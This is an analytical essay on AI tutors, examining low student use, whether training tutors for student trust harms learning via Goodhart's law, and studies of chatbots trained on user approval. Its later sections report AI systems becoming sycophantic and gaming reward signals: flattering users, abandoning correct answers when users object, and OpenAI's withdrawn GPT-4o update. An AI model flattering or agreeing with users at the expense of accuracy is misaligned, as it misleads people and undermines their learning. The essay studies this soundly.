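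In the chat records, students with unrestricted access started with the textbook and gradually asked the tutor more questions. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think this interrupted their learning.

Unlike the students in the Turkish and Maryland studies, these students had no work to hand in. They earned €0.25 for each correct answer on the unassisted test, so the tutor could help them only by teaching them something. A student with graded homework can also benefit from a tutor that does it for her. The laboratory blocked other websites and left students with little else to do for 25 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that students can use a tutor freely without neglecting their reading, but not that they would do so at home the night before a deadline. Students took the test straight afterwards, so the experiment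 also doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

Students who knew less at the start gained most, as did those who reported less procrastination and distraction. This complicates Li's advice to keep chatbots away from beginners, who have the most to gain from explanations but are also the least able to notice when one is wrong. Whether to follow that advice should depend on how often the tutor makes mistakes. The Berlin tutor drew its answers from a clear introductory textbook, whereas the statistics chatbot contained deliberate errors.

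### Tutors that students ignore

Low use is an old problem for educational software. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, Laurence Holt describes a Khan Academy study covering 99 school districts. Students who used the practice website for at least 30 minutes a week, as recommended, gained 0.26 SD. But only 4.7% of students used it that much, and Holt found similarly low figures for competing products. If nobody else gained anything, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD.

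Even the 0.26 SD may be partly due to the kind of student who does as recommended. A teacher told Holt that students who are more motivated to learn are more likely to choose to use the website.

The Khanmigo trial shows the same problem with an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low removed most of the usual obstacles to using a tutor by putting Khanmigo into remedial maths sessions that students already had to attend. According to *One Click Away*, 96% of students tried it. But the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were answers of a word or two or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students' scores rose about as much as one would expect from practice on Khan Academy without AI.

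In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that many students first tried to get answers out of Khanmigo, and largely stopped using it when it gave them hints and questions. That is awkward for designers, because withholding answers was meant to keep students from relying on the tutor too much. Khan Academy has since redesigned it to offer little more than a hint and encouragement to students who haven't tried a problem, but to open automatically after a mistake. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Barshay that he also plans to give students credit for working through a mistake with the tutor.

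These students used Khanmigo very little, but it is less clear whether they relied on it too little, because that depends on how much its help would have taught them. *One Click Away* describes a companion experiment that randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effects on a test a week later were small and uncertain, so the students who ignored Khanmigo may not have learned much less by doing so.

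Younger children also used an AI tutor less than planned. Stanford SCALE's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them* describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary school pupils. Schools set aside time for at least two half-hour sessions a week, but pupils used the tutor far less. *One Click Away* reports that encouragement from human tutors raised pupils' use of the AI tutor but not their reading achievement.

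#### Half the pupils, two problems a week

A maths practice website called Goblins reached more of its pupils. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of its use by 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers set the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all.

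About half the pupils reached that level, and a modest benefit for that many can raise the overall average more than a large benefit for a few. If Goblins caused the whole difference, it would have raised the average across all 6,000 pupils by about 0.055 SD, more than four times the 0.01 SD worked out above for Khan Academy.

But the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because pupils who did more problems may already have been keener on maths. Two problems a week is also a much lower threshold than the usual 30 minutes. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for that long, so by that standard it had the five-percent problem too.

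Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, suspects that pupils liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Teachers' control over the assignments may also have mattered. Education Next reports that a study of another maths program, DreamBox, found that differences in use had more to do with schools and teachers than with students' preferences.

### Enough trust to begin

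Students may ignore an AI tutor for reasons unrelated to trust, although people who want to increase trust in these tutors often cite low use as a reason. Education Next describes a classroom where few students watched a program's explanatory videos because each one counted as a hint and lost them points. Khan Academy's leaders said that students struggled to come up with questions for Khanmigo. *One Click Away* also suggests that students may put off effort, stick to routines and avoid asking for help. Making a tutor more trustworthy would not remove any of these problems.

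Distrust may have mattered more in a study of undergraduates who took a science or maths quiz in a peer-led learning programme. *AI and College Student Learning*, the abstract of a research talk, reports that researchers randomly assigned 660 students to use ChatGPT briefly, use it in a more engaged way, or not use it. More than half of those assigned to use it didn't. The researchers conclude that students trusted knowledgeable classmates more, which is plausible, but asking a classmate may simply have been easier or more pleasant.

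Among students who followed their instructions, brief use lowered quiz scores and engaged use raised them. Students had the chatbot's help on these quizzes, so the scores don't measure what they learned. But the results suggest that persuading more students to open a chatbot could hurt or help, depending on how they use it.

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested the two steps separately in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, using a chatbot built around the course materials. Before the midterm, a random third of students received messages encouraging them to use the chatbot. Before the final, a newly chosen random half of the students received emails explaining how to learn with it by asking for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions and checking its answers.

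| Messages to students | Use of the chatbot | Perceived usefulness | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to use it | 11 percentage points more students used it | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Guidance on how to use it | 10 percentage points more used it like a tutor | 0.38 SD higher | 0.21 SD higher |

We can't conclude that getting more students to use the chatbot did nothing, because the encouragement changed the behaviour of only about one student in nine. Even if using the chatbot had raised each of those students' scores by 0.3 SD, the average would have risen by only 0.03 SD, far too little to detect among 303 students.

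The effect of guidance needs as much scrutiny as the Maryland result. If the whole improvement had come from the 10% of students who switched to using the chatbot like a tutor, each would have gained about 2.1 SD, which is hard to believe. The emails may also have helped students who already used the chatbot that way, or improved how students studied without it. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

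In the guidance experiment, perceived usefulness and unassisted exam scores rose together. Students rated the chatbot just before the exam, so their ratings weren't a reaction to how the exam had gone. This is some of the better evidence that higher ratings can accompany more learning. However, emails explaining how helpful a chatbot can be might raise its ratings even if nobody learned more. Gallegos changed the advice students received, not the chatbot or how much they trusted it.

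The case for trust depends on what share of a class uses a tutor and how much those students learn from it on average. If the others gain nothing, the class's average gain is the product of the two. Suppose students who use the tutor gain 10 points on average, and greater trust raises use from 20% to 80%. The class's average gain then rises from 2 points to 8. Now suppose that even more trust raises use to 90%, but students stop checking answers and working through the steps, so users gain only 7 points on average. The class's average gain then falls to 6.3 points.

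These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the turning point for a real tutor. They illustrate why low use is a reason to want enough trust for students to start using a tutor, but not a reason to keep raising trust after that. They also suggest a limit to experiments such as the one by Pitts and colleagues, in which every student saw every recommendation. Trust could only affect what students did with the advice, so the experiment would miss any benefit from persuading a reluctant student to ask for help.

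## Why a tutor trained to raise trust may teach less

The gentlest way for a developer to raise students' trust in a tutor is to set a goal, such as raising the average trust rating from 3.8 to 4.2 by the end of the year, and let the staff work out how to reach it. A developer can also build several versions, survey the students who use each one, and keep the version with the highest trust rating. The most forceful way is to use ratings as a reward in training. Students, or a program that predicts their ratings, score the tutor's replies, and training adjusts the language model to produce more of the kinds of reply that score well. After thousands of rounds, the tutor may behave in ways that no designer planned.

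A training target can reward approval without mentioning trust. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that compares two tutors' lessons and picks the one that better fits a student's learning preference. The student's complaints count against a tutor, "even if it adapts afterwards", and satisfied replies count for it. One such preference is to be told things clearly, "not quizzed or asked to guess". This is a reasonable way to judge whether a tutor suits a student, but a tutor trained on these verdicts would be penalized whenever a quiz annoyed such a student, even if the quiz taught her something.

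### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

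In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks a lot of noise. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a tutor and keeps the most trusted. That version probably teaches a little better than average, but it probably also had an easygoing group of students that week, so its teaching won't be as exceptional as its rating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to deal with, since a developer who knows about the noise can expect less from the winner.

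Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Among existing tutors, the more encouraging ones may be more trusted and better at keeping students working. But a tutor that congratulates a student on every message, even the wrong ones, is far outside that range, so experience with ordinary tutors is a poor guide to how well it would teach.

A developer can also change a feature that accompanies good teaching but doesn't cause it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but a system that learns to write longer answers won't necessarily write better ones. Similarly, carefully built tutors may cite textbooks, and students may trust them more for it. Adding citations to a carelessly built tutor could raise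 trust without making its explanations clearer.

In adversarial Goodhart, people with goals of their own distort the measure. If a school district paid a company according to students' trust ratings, the company could ask for the ratings right after an easy question. Students could also give the tutor top ratings whenever it did their homework. Economists have long studied this problem in pay. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that paying people by a measure that differs from the employer's real objective generally fails to give them the best incentives.

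*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That variant is the mildest, because if noise were the only problem, choosing the most trusted tutor would still be better than choosing at random. Under the other variants, it can be worse.

### The argument against training for trust

The argument that such training will harm teaching has five premises:

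1. A developer can raise trust without improving the teaching.
2. Some cheap ways of raising trust, such as agreeing with students, praising them and giving them answers, reduce learning.
3. Optimising for trust finds the cheap ways.
4. Students can't feel the loss, so their ratings don't correct it.
5. Students who trust a tutor more check it less, which hides its mistakes.

If some easy ways of gaining trust harm learning, and training leads the tutor to use them, the teaching will get worse. The premises about feeling and checking mainly explain why nobody would notice.

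#### Raising trust alone

The first premise is the best supported. Corbett and Tangen's participants came to trust AI more even after only chatting with it about an unrelated topic. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) found a similar gap between approval and learning in mathematics. They taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate. After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also read a general explanation, and a third also got a language model's explanation of any mistake they had made. A fourth group worked through any mistakes with a Socratic tutor. Everyone then rated the session and took a test without help.

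On average, the three groups that got explanations or tutoring rated the feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the group that saw only answers, but they didn't score reliably higher on the test. The Socratic tutor accounts for part of that difference in ratings. The published comparisons imply that written explanations alone raised ratings by about 0.34 SD and scores on the practised types of problem by about 0.11 SD, with a plausible range for scores of about −0.13 to 0.35. The explanations therefore seem to have raised ratings more than learning, but the two effects could be equal.

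*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that measures of engagement were the most consistent predictors of whether students rated an AI tutor's feedback as highly helpful. Most measures of the feedback's teaching quality had weak or inconsistent links to the ratings. This is only indirect evidence about learning, because feedback that looks well designed doesn't always teach more.

A sceptic could reply that trust gained without good teaching won't last, because students who fail an exam will blame the tutor. Corbett and Tangen, and Asher and colleagues, each studied only a single session, so their results can't settle this. A better test would give two groups the same explanations for a whole term and vary only the tutor's tone, or whether it had a badge saying that teachers had approved it. If trust stayed higher in one group but both did equally well on unassisted exams, that would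 confirm the first premise.

#### Agreement, praise and answers

The strongest evidence for the second premise concerns giving answers. The Turkish students who could get answers from GPT Base did worse in the exam than classmates who had only a textbook. Agreeing with students is also an obvious danger. A student who thinks 3/4 + 1/6 = 4/10 will keep making the same mistake if her tutor agrees, and she may like the tutor more for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported more trust in a sycophantic model, one that agrees with or flatters people at the expense of accuracy.

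The case against praise is weaker. In a sample conversation that Asher and colleagues published, the Socratic tutor responds to a wrong equation with "You're off to a great start". Its students still did better on the practised types of problem than those who read explanations. Praise probably does most harm when it replaces a correction, and this tutor followed its praise with a question that exposed the mistake.

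Even giving answers can be harmless. People in the fencing experiment who saw only the correct answer did about as well on the test as those who got more help. But they had to attempt each problem first, while the Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying.

Refusing to give answers can also cause problems. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors supervising Google's LearnLM often had to step in when students lost patience with its Socratic questions. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, some students were frustrated when the tutor wouldn't answer directly, while others relied on its output uncritically. The claim that a tutor trained to raise trust may teach less is therefore most convincing when the tutor gives answers before students have tried or agrees with their mistakes.

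A proper test would change one behaviour at a time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a useful design for studying a chatbot's agreement with its users. In the study, 557 people tried to find a rule with a chatbot's help. It compared feedback that confirmed people's ideas with feedback that disconfirmed them, and measured how many people found the rule and how confident they became. Adding a delayed, unassisted test would make this a good experiment on tutoring, and researchers could test praise and early answers in the same way.

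#### Whether optimisation finds the shortcuts

The third premise has some support from theory. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system with limited resources whose target includes only some of the things people care about. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, everything left out of the target falls to its lowest possible level. If anything left out were still above that level, the system could raise its score by taking more from it.

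In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The designers included only revenue and engagement quality in the system's target. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls.

A tutoring session also has limited resources, because time spent on hard practice questions can't be spent on something more pleasant. But the theorem applies fully only if the target doesn't depend on learning, and trust may partly depend on it.

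The Socratic tutor is the best counterexample to this premise. Compared with the groups that read explanations, its students rated the feedback 0.34 SD more helpful and their own learning 0.52 SD higher. They also scored 0.24 SD higher on the types of problem they had practised, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.048) and the advantage didn't extend to other problems. A developer who picked the design students rated highest of the four would also have picked the one with the best test results on the practised types.

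However, the researchers built all four designs to teach. None of them did the practice problems for people or agreed with their errors, so none could get higher ratings through these harmful shortcuts. Training a tutor on ratings could produce such shortcuts, even if nobody intended them. A direct test would train copies of one tutor for trust, each more intensively than the last, and measure what students learned from each. The nearest existing evidence comes from chatbots trained on user approval outside education.

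#### Whether students would notice

The physics students at Harvard thought they had learned less from the classes that taught them more, which supports the fourth premise. But the learners in the fencing experiment judged the Socratic tutor correctly before they took the test. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the Socratic tutor would not improve learning, so in this case the learners' ratings were more accurate than the researchers' prediction.

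The tutor led these learners to a correct equation after 64% of their errors, so they could see themselves getting problems right, a useful clue to how much they were learning. Those who corrected more of their errors also scored higher on the test and rated their learning higher. Correcting errors may not have caused either result, since able students may simply have corrected more. But completing a problem should be a better sign of learning than following a fluent explanation, provided the tutor's hints didn't supply most of the solution.

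Schools could test whether students' ratings correct themselves by telling a random half of students their results on unassisted tests throughout the term. If only those students came to prefer the tutor that taught them more, the ratings would correct themselves only when students knew their results.

Asking experts instead of students may not solve the problem, because an expert's approval is also a proxy for learning. Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems written by different AI tutors, and separately scored the AI tutors' conversations for good teaching habits. Some AI tutors that ranked poorly on these measures still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors.

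#### Whether trust hides mistakes

Several studies have found that people who trust an AI more catch fewer of its errors, as the fifth premise predicts, though catching errors may have lowered the trust of those who caught more. *Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* (2025), an opinion article, suggests that students may feel guilty about questioning a friendly tutor. But it also says that evidence from real tutoring is still emerging, and that the same friendliness may help anxious or shy students.

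Raising trust might not reduce learning much, however. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed relied on AI because it was convenient and private, even though they didn't much trust it. If convenience matters more than trust, a student working at 2 a.m. may copy an answer whether or not she believes it. Less checking would also do less harm if the tutor rarely made mistakes.

To settle this, researchers could raise trust in a random half of students, then ask all the students how much they trust the tutor before they start. They could then show everyone the same few planted errors and count how many each group catches.

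Developers also need students to report errors. In StudentBench, students could dispute the answer to a practice problem, and they disputed about 11% of the maths answers from one tutor, GPT-5.4 mini. Tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to get fewer disputes in maths (rank correlation 0.71), so the disputes probably partly reflected quality. If greater trust discouraged students from disputing answers, a tutor could appear to improve while making as many mistakes as before.

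### Picking the most trusted of 100 tutors

How much harm optimisation does depends partly on how the developer goes about it. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a tutor and keeps the one students trust most. If trust varies among the versions along a bell curve, the winner will typically be about 2.5 SD above average. If trust and learning are also related by a straight line, with a correlation of *r* among the versions, then a version whose trust is *z* SD above average has an

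expected learning advantage = *r* × *z*.

| Correlation among versions | Expected learning advantage of the most trusted version |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 SD |
| 0 | None |
| −0.3 | −0.75 SD |

A modest positive correlation between trust and learning makes a trust survey useful for choosing among versions of a tutor. Choosing the version with the best learning results would improve learning by 2.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the most trusted version would achieve 30% of that improvement.

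The advantage of 0.75 SD is measured against the spread among tutor versions, not among students, so it isn't directly comparable with the much smaller effects usually found in education. In StudentBench, the average gains of 12 tutors differed by about four points from worst to best, which suggests an SD of roughly one point, and chance could explain much of that spread. If the SD among versions were one point, choosing the most trusted version would raise test scores by about three quarters of a point.

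Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign" because the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, even though the proxy and the goal become less correlated among the remaining candidates. For example, if the overall correlation between trust and learning is 0.3, the correlation among the most trusted tenth of versions is only about 0.13. A developer comparing only those versions might conclude that trust ratings were useless, even though selecting by them had already improved learning.

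The model assumes that the developer built the versions without trying to raise trust and that the line stays straight at the extremes. It also requires a correlation among versions, and a correlation among one tutor's students can't substitute for it. Finally, the model assumes a bell curve, which makes it very unlikely that any version is trusted vastly more than its teaching deserves.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the gap between the measure and the goal is occasionally enormous, the highest scores can come mostly from candidates with enormous gaps. If 99 versions of a tutor were ordinary and one did students' homework for them, that one might score highest on a trust survey.

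They call the result "weak" Goodhart when raising the measure further is useless, and "strong" Goodhart when it does harm. They estimate that in such conditions, safely choosing the top 1% of candidates could require a correlation of 0.99995.

### Dividing effort between teaching and flattery

Even a perfect correlation can mislead a developer who changes the tutor instead of choosing among existing versions. Let *x* be the effort a tutor puts into teaching and *y* the effort it puts into flattery, and suppose that

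trust = *x* + 2*y*

learning = *x* − 0.5*y*.

Teaching raises both trust and learning. Flattery raises trust twice as much as teaching does, but reduces learning. The developer has three versions of the tutor, which flatter students equally and differ only in how much effort goes into teaching.

| Version | Teaching (*x*) | Flattery (*y*) | Trust | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing version A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
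| Existing version B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Existing version C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Trained for trust | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Trained for learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Among the existing versions, trust and learning correlate perfectly, so the developer decides to train a new version to maximise trust. It has one unit of effort to divide, which means that *x* = 1 − *y*. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

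trust = 1 + *y*

learning = 1 − 1.5*y*.

Any effort moved from teaching to flattery now raises trust and lowers learning. The most trusted tutor spends all its effort on flattery, and learning falls to −0.5, below the zero expected from a tutor that neither teaches nor flatters. The original data were accurate, but every version of the tutor flattered students equally, so nobody could have used the data to work out the effect of flattery. A good correlation between trust and learning before optimisation therefore doesn't justify optimising for trust.

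Something similar has happened in medicine. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes how researchers expected hormone replacement therapy to protect women from heart disease, partly because it lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol generally have a lower risk. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Statins also lower cholesterol, but they reduce cardiovascular events. A doctor who saw only the cholesterol results couldn't have told which treatment was harmful. Similarly, a developer who sees only trust ratings can't tell whether a tutor is teaching students or flattering them.

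Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this pattern to define reward hacking, which occurs when a proxy correlates with the real goal under a system's existing behaviour, but optimising the proxy gives worse results on that goal than the existing behaviour did. They recommend penalising the system for moving too far from its existing behaviour, and found that this helped in several test settings. In the invented example, if the tutor could not change how much it flattered students, it could raise trust only by teaching better.

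The result depends heavily on flattery raising trust more than the same amount of effort spent teaching. If one unit of flattery raised trust by 0.8 instead of 2, the most trusted tutor would only teach. Flattery may also have diminishing returns, since a tenth compliment probably impresses a student less than the first. If trust were *x* + √*y*, the most trusted tutor would put a quarter of its effort into flattery, and learning would be 0.625, which is worse than the best possible result of 1 but much better than −0.5.

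The model also assumes that flattery always harms learning, that a tutor can exchange teaching for flattery at a constant rate, and that students never lose trust after a bad exam. It leaves out the possibility that some students won't use a tutor until they trust it more, which could make a little flattery worthwhile.

### When trust would be a good target

The strongest reply to the argument is that it concerns induced trust, which comes from things that would work just as well for an unreliable tutor, such as flattery, a confident tone or a badge. Earned trust comes from evidence that the tutor is reliable, such as a record of answers students could check. To tell which kind of trust a change produces, a developer can ask whether it would have raised trust in a bad tutor just as much.

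Training a tutor to earn students' trust would be a good way to make it accurate if students could find out when it was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people clearly adjusted to an assistant's record only if they saw the correct answers. A developer who wanted trust ratings to reflect accuracy would therefore have to show students the correct answers before asking for the ratings.

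But an accurate tutor may still teach little. Trust would be a good target for learning only if students saw what they could do without the tutor, perhaps by taking a test and getting their results before rating the tutor. If their ratings then depended only on teaching, so that trust equalled *x* in the second model, maximising trust would also maximise learning. But such ratings would cost more to collect, and a developer who had the test results could use those instead.

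Another reply is that trust may be harmless as one measure among several. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies could make a target more robust. In the second model, suppose the developer gives trust a weight of *w* and a good measure of learning a weight of 1 − *w*. The combined score is then

1 + (2.5*w* − 1.5)*y*.

If trust has less than 60% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined score, and the highest-scoring tutor doesn't flatter at all. Above 60%, the highest-scoring tutor does nothing but flatter. So rewarding trust is harmless in this example as long as learning has enough weight, but the developer of a real tutor wouldn't know where the threshold was.

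Adding measures helps only if they don't share a weakness. A developer who combined trust with satisfaction and perceived usefulness might have three measures that flattery could raise, and no measure of learning.

Another way to limit the damage is to set a minimum level of trust. If the developer in the second model required trust of at least 1.1 and otherwise maximised learning, the tutor would put a tenth of its effort into flattery and learning would be 0.85.

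## What happened when AI systems were trained on user approval

Companies already train general-purpose chatbots partly on which responses people like. Approval overlaps with trust but isn't the same thing, so these chatbots are only indirect evidence about a tutor trained to be trusted.

### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies. They usually also show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. People can't judge millions of replies, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. In a common version, if one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted odds that people prefer it are *e*ᵈ to 1, so about 73% of people would be expected to choose a reply with a one-point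 lead.

Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty of strength *β* for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This process can turn a mild preference into a constant habit. Suppose that 60% of people choose a flattering reply over an equally accurate plain one, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the model flatters users in half its replies before training. The behaviour with the best score after the penalty then has

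odds of flattering = 1.5^(1/*β*).

If *β* is 1, the model will flatter users 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who preferred flattering replies. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of flattery are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model will flatter users 98% of the time, even though four in ten people preferred replies without flattery. This happens without anyone having to ask for flattery.

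*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train a language model on the approval of ordinary users, measured by the heart emoji they can add to a chatbot's message. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, but the researchers used a million examples to train a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of the same language model to be helpful and safe, giving predicted hearts no weight in the first version's reward, a little in the second's and more in the third's.

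In a live test, users gave the second version 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third 28% more. The replies became more cheerful, but their helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the third version. Training the model too hard to earn hearts could also make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so a goodbye could earn one without improving the answer, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

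Hearts were a reasonable target. New users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated with helpfulness. Even so, the helpfulness score fell when hearts became part of the reward. That score came from another reward model, so we can't conclude that the replies helped real people less. The score may also have fallen simply because training for hearts left less room to train for helpfulness.

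### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

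Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

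A school that chose a tutor after a pilot survey could easily make the same mistake. The people who tried the model approved of it, and their approval did not reveal the problem.

This account doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the ratings. The company notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contain useful information.

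In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help a general chatbot, but it wouldn't ensure that a tutor teaches, because a student could be satisfied all year with one that did her homework.

### Whether people trust an assistant that agrees with them

Sycophancy can raise trust as well as approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot had hidden instructions, assigned at random, to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

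After eight exchanges, people whose chatbot took their side rated its capability and reliability 0.43 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7, and its honesty and morality 0.45 points higher. They were also more likely to say they would use it again, but they had become surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

These differences in trust are modest, at 8% and 9%, and they may exaggerate the appeal of flattery. The other chatbot condemned what people had done, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The criticism may have lowered people's ratings more than the flattery raised them. A good tutor isn't much like the critical chatbot, because it can say that an answer is wrong without disapproving of the student.

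In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 adults each discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with about a third expected by chance.

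People who chose the sycophantic assistant often said it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. So people can prefer an assistant that agrees with them without thinking its advice is better. The sycophantic assistant was still the most popular of the three, so a developer who chose by popularity would have kept it.

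In a three-week experiment with 1,364 adults, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people assigned to a sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people assigned to a neutral one did. This is some evidence that users won't soon see through flattery. However, the participants were discussing friendships and habits, where there is often no correct answer, and they received no exam results. Students preparing for a test may be more eager to hear when they are wrong.

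Both studies used assistants that were instructed to be agreeable, not trained on user approval. The results therefore show what users might reward, but not what a model would learn from those rewards.

### Training a model to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests what happens when training makes a model sound friendlier. It defines warmth as how far a model's replies suggest good intentions, which includes seeming trustworthy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping the facts the same, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

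The warm models made more mistakes. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user also stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France, it rose by 11 points. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6.)

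The training process doesn't seem to explain the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on a standard mathematics test, and all but the smallest did so on a broad knowledge test. A developer who checked a friendly new tutor only on such tests could miss these errors.

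Nobody rated the warm replies during training, so this experiment shows that a change in style can reduce accuracy even without a reward for approval. It doesn't show that warmth always reduces accuracy. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, but they didn't test either idea.

### Preference data that looks harmless

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that removing flattering replies from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then had a simulated user object to each answer. OLMo 3, a small model whose training data is public, abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

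The preference data contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user. But in about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected reply from a small one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when users objected. A model trained on only those pairs gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that training favoured the small model's replies, reduced the rate to 0.6%. The tendency to give in apparently passed from one model to another through replies that had no visible connection to it.

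Preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. The sycophancy rate of Tülu 3, another open model, fell slightly after its original preference training. The preferences in this study came from AI models, not users, so its results are evidence about the training method rather than about user approval.

### When a student suggests the answer

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested for sycophancy in simulated tutoring by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's guess. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 68% right without a guess. Mentioning the correct answer raised its accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, differing by at most about 8 points between right and wrong guesses. GPT-4.1, though newer than GPT-4o, switched to the student's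 suggestion more often.

A test of overall accuracy could fail to show these shifts. If we apply the largest shifts to a student whose guesses are right half the time, the smallest model would be right on about 83% of the questions she had right and 53% of those she had wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be 68%, but it would be less reliable on the questions where she needed correcting.

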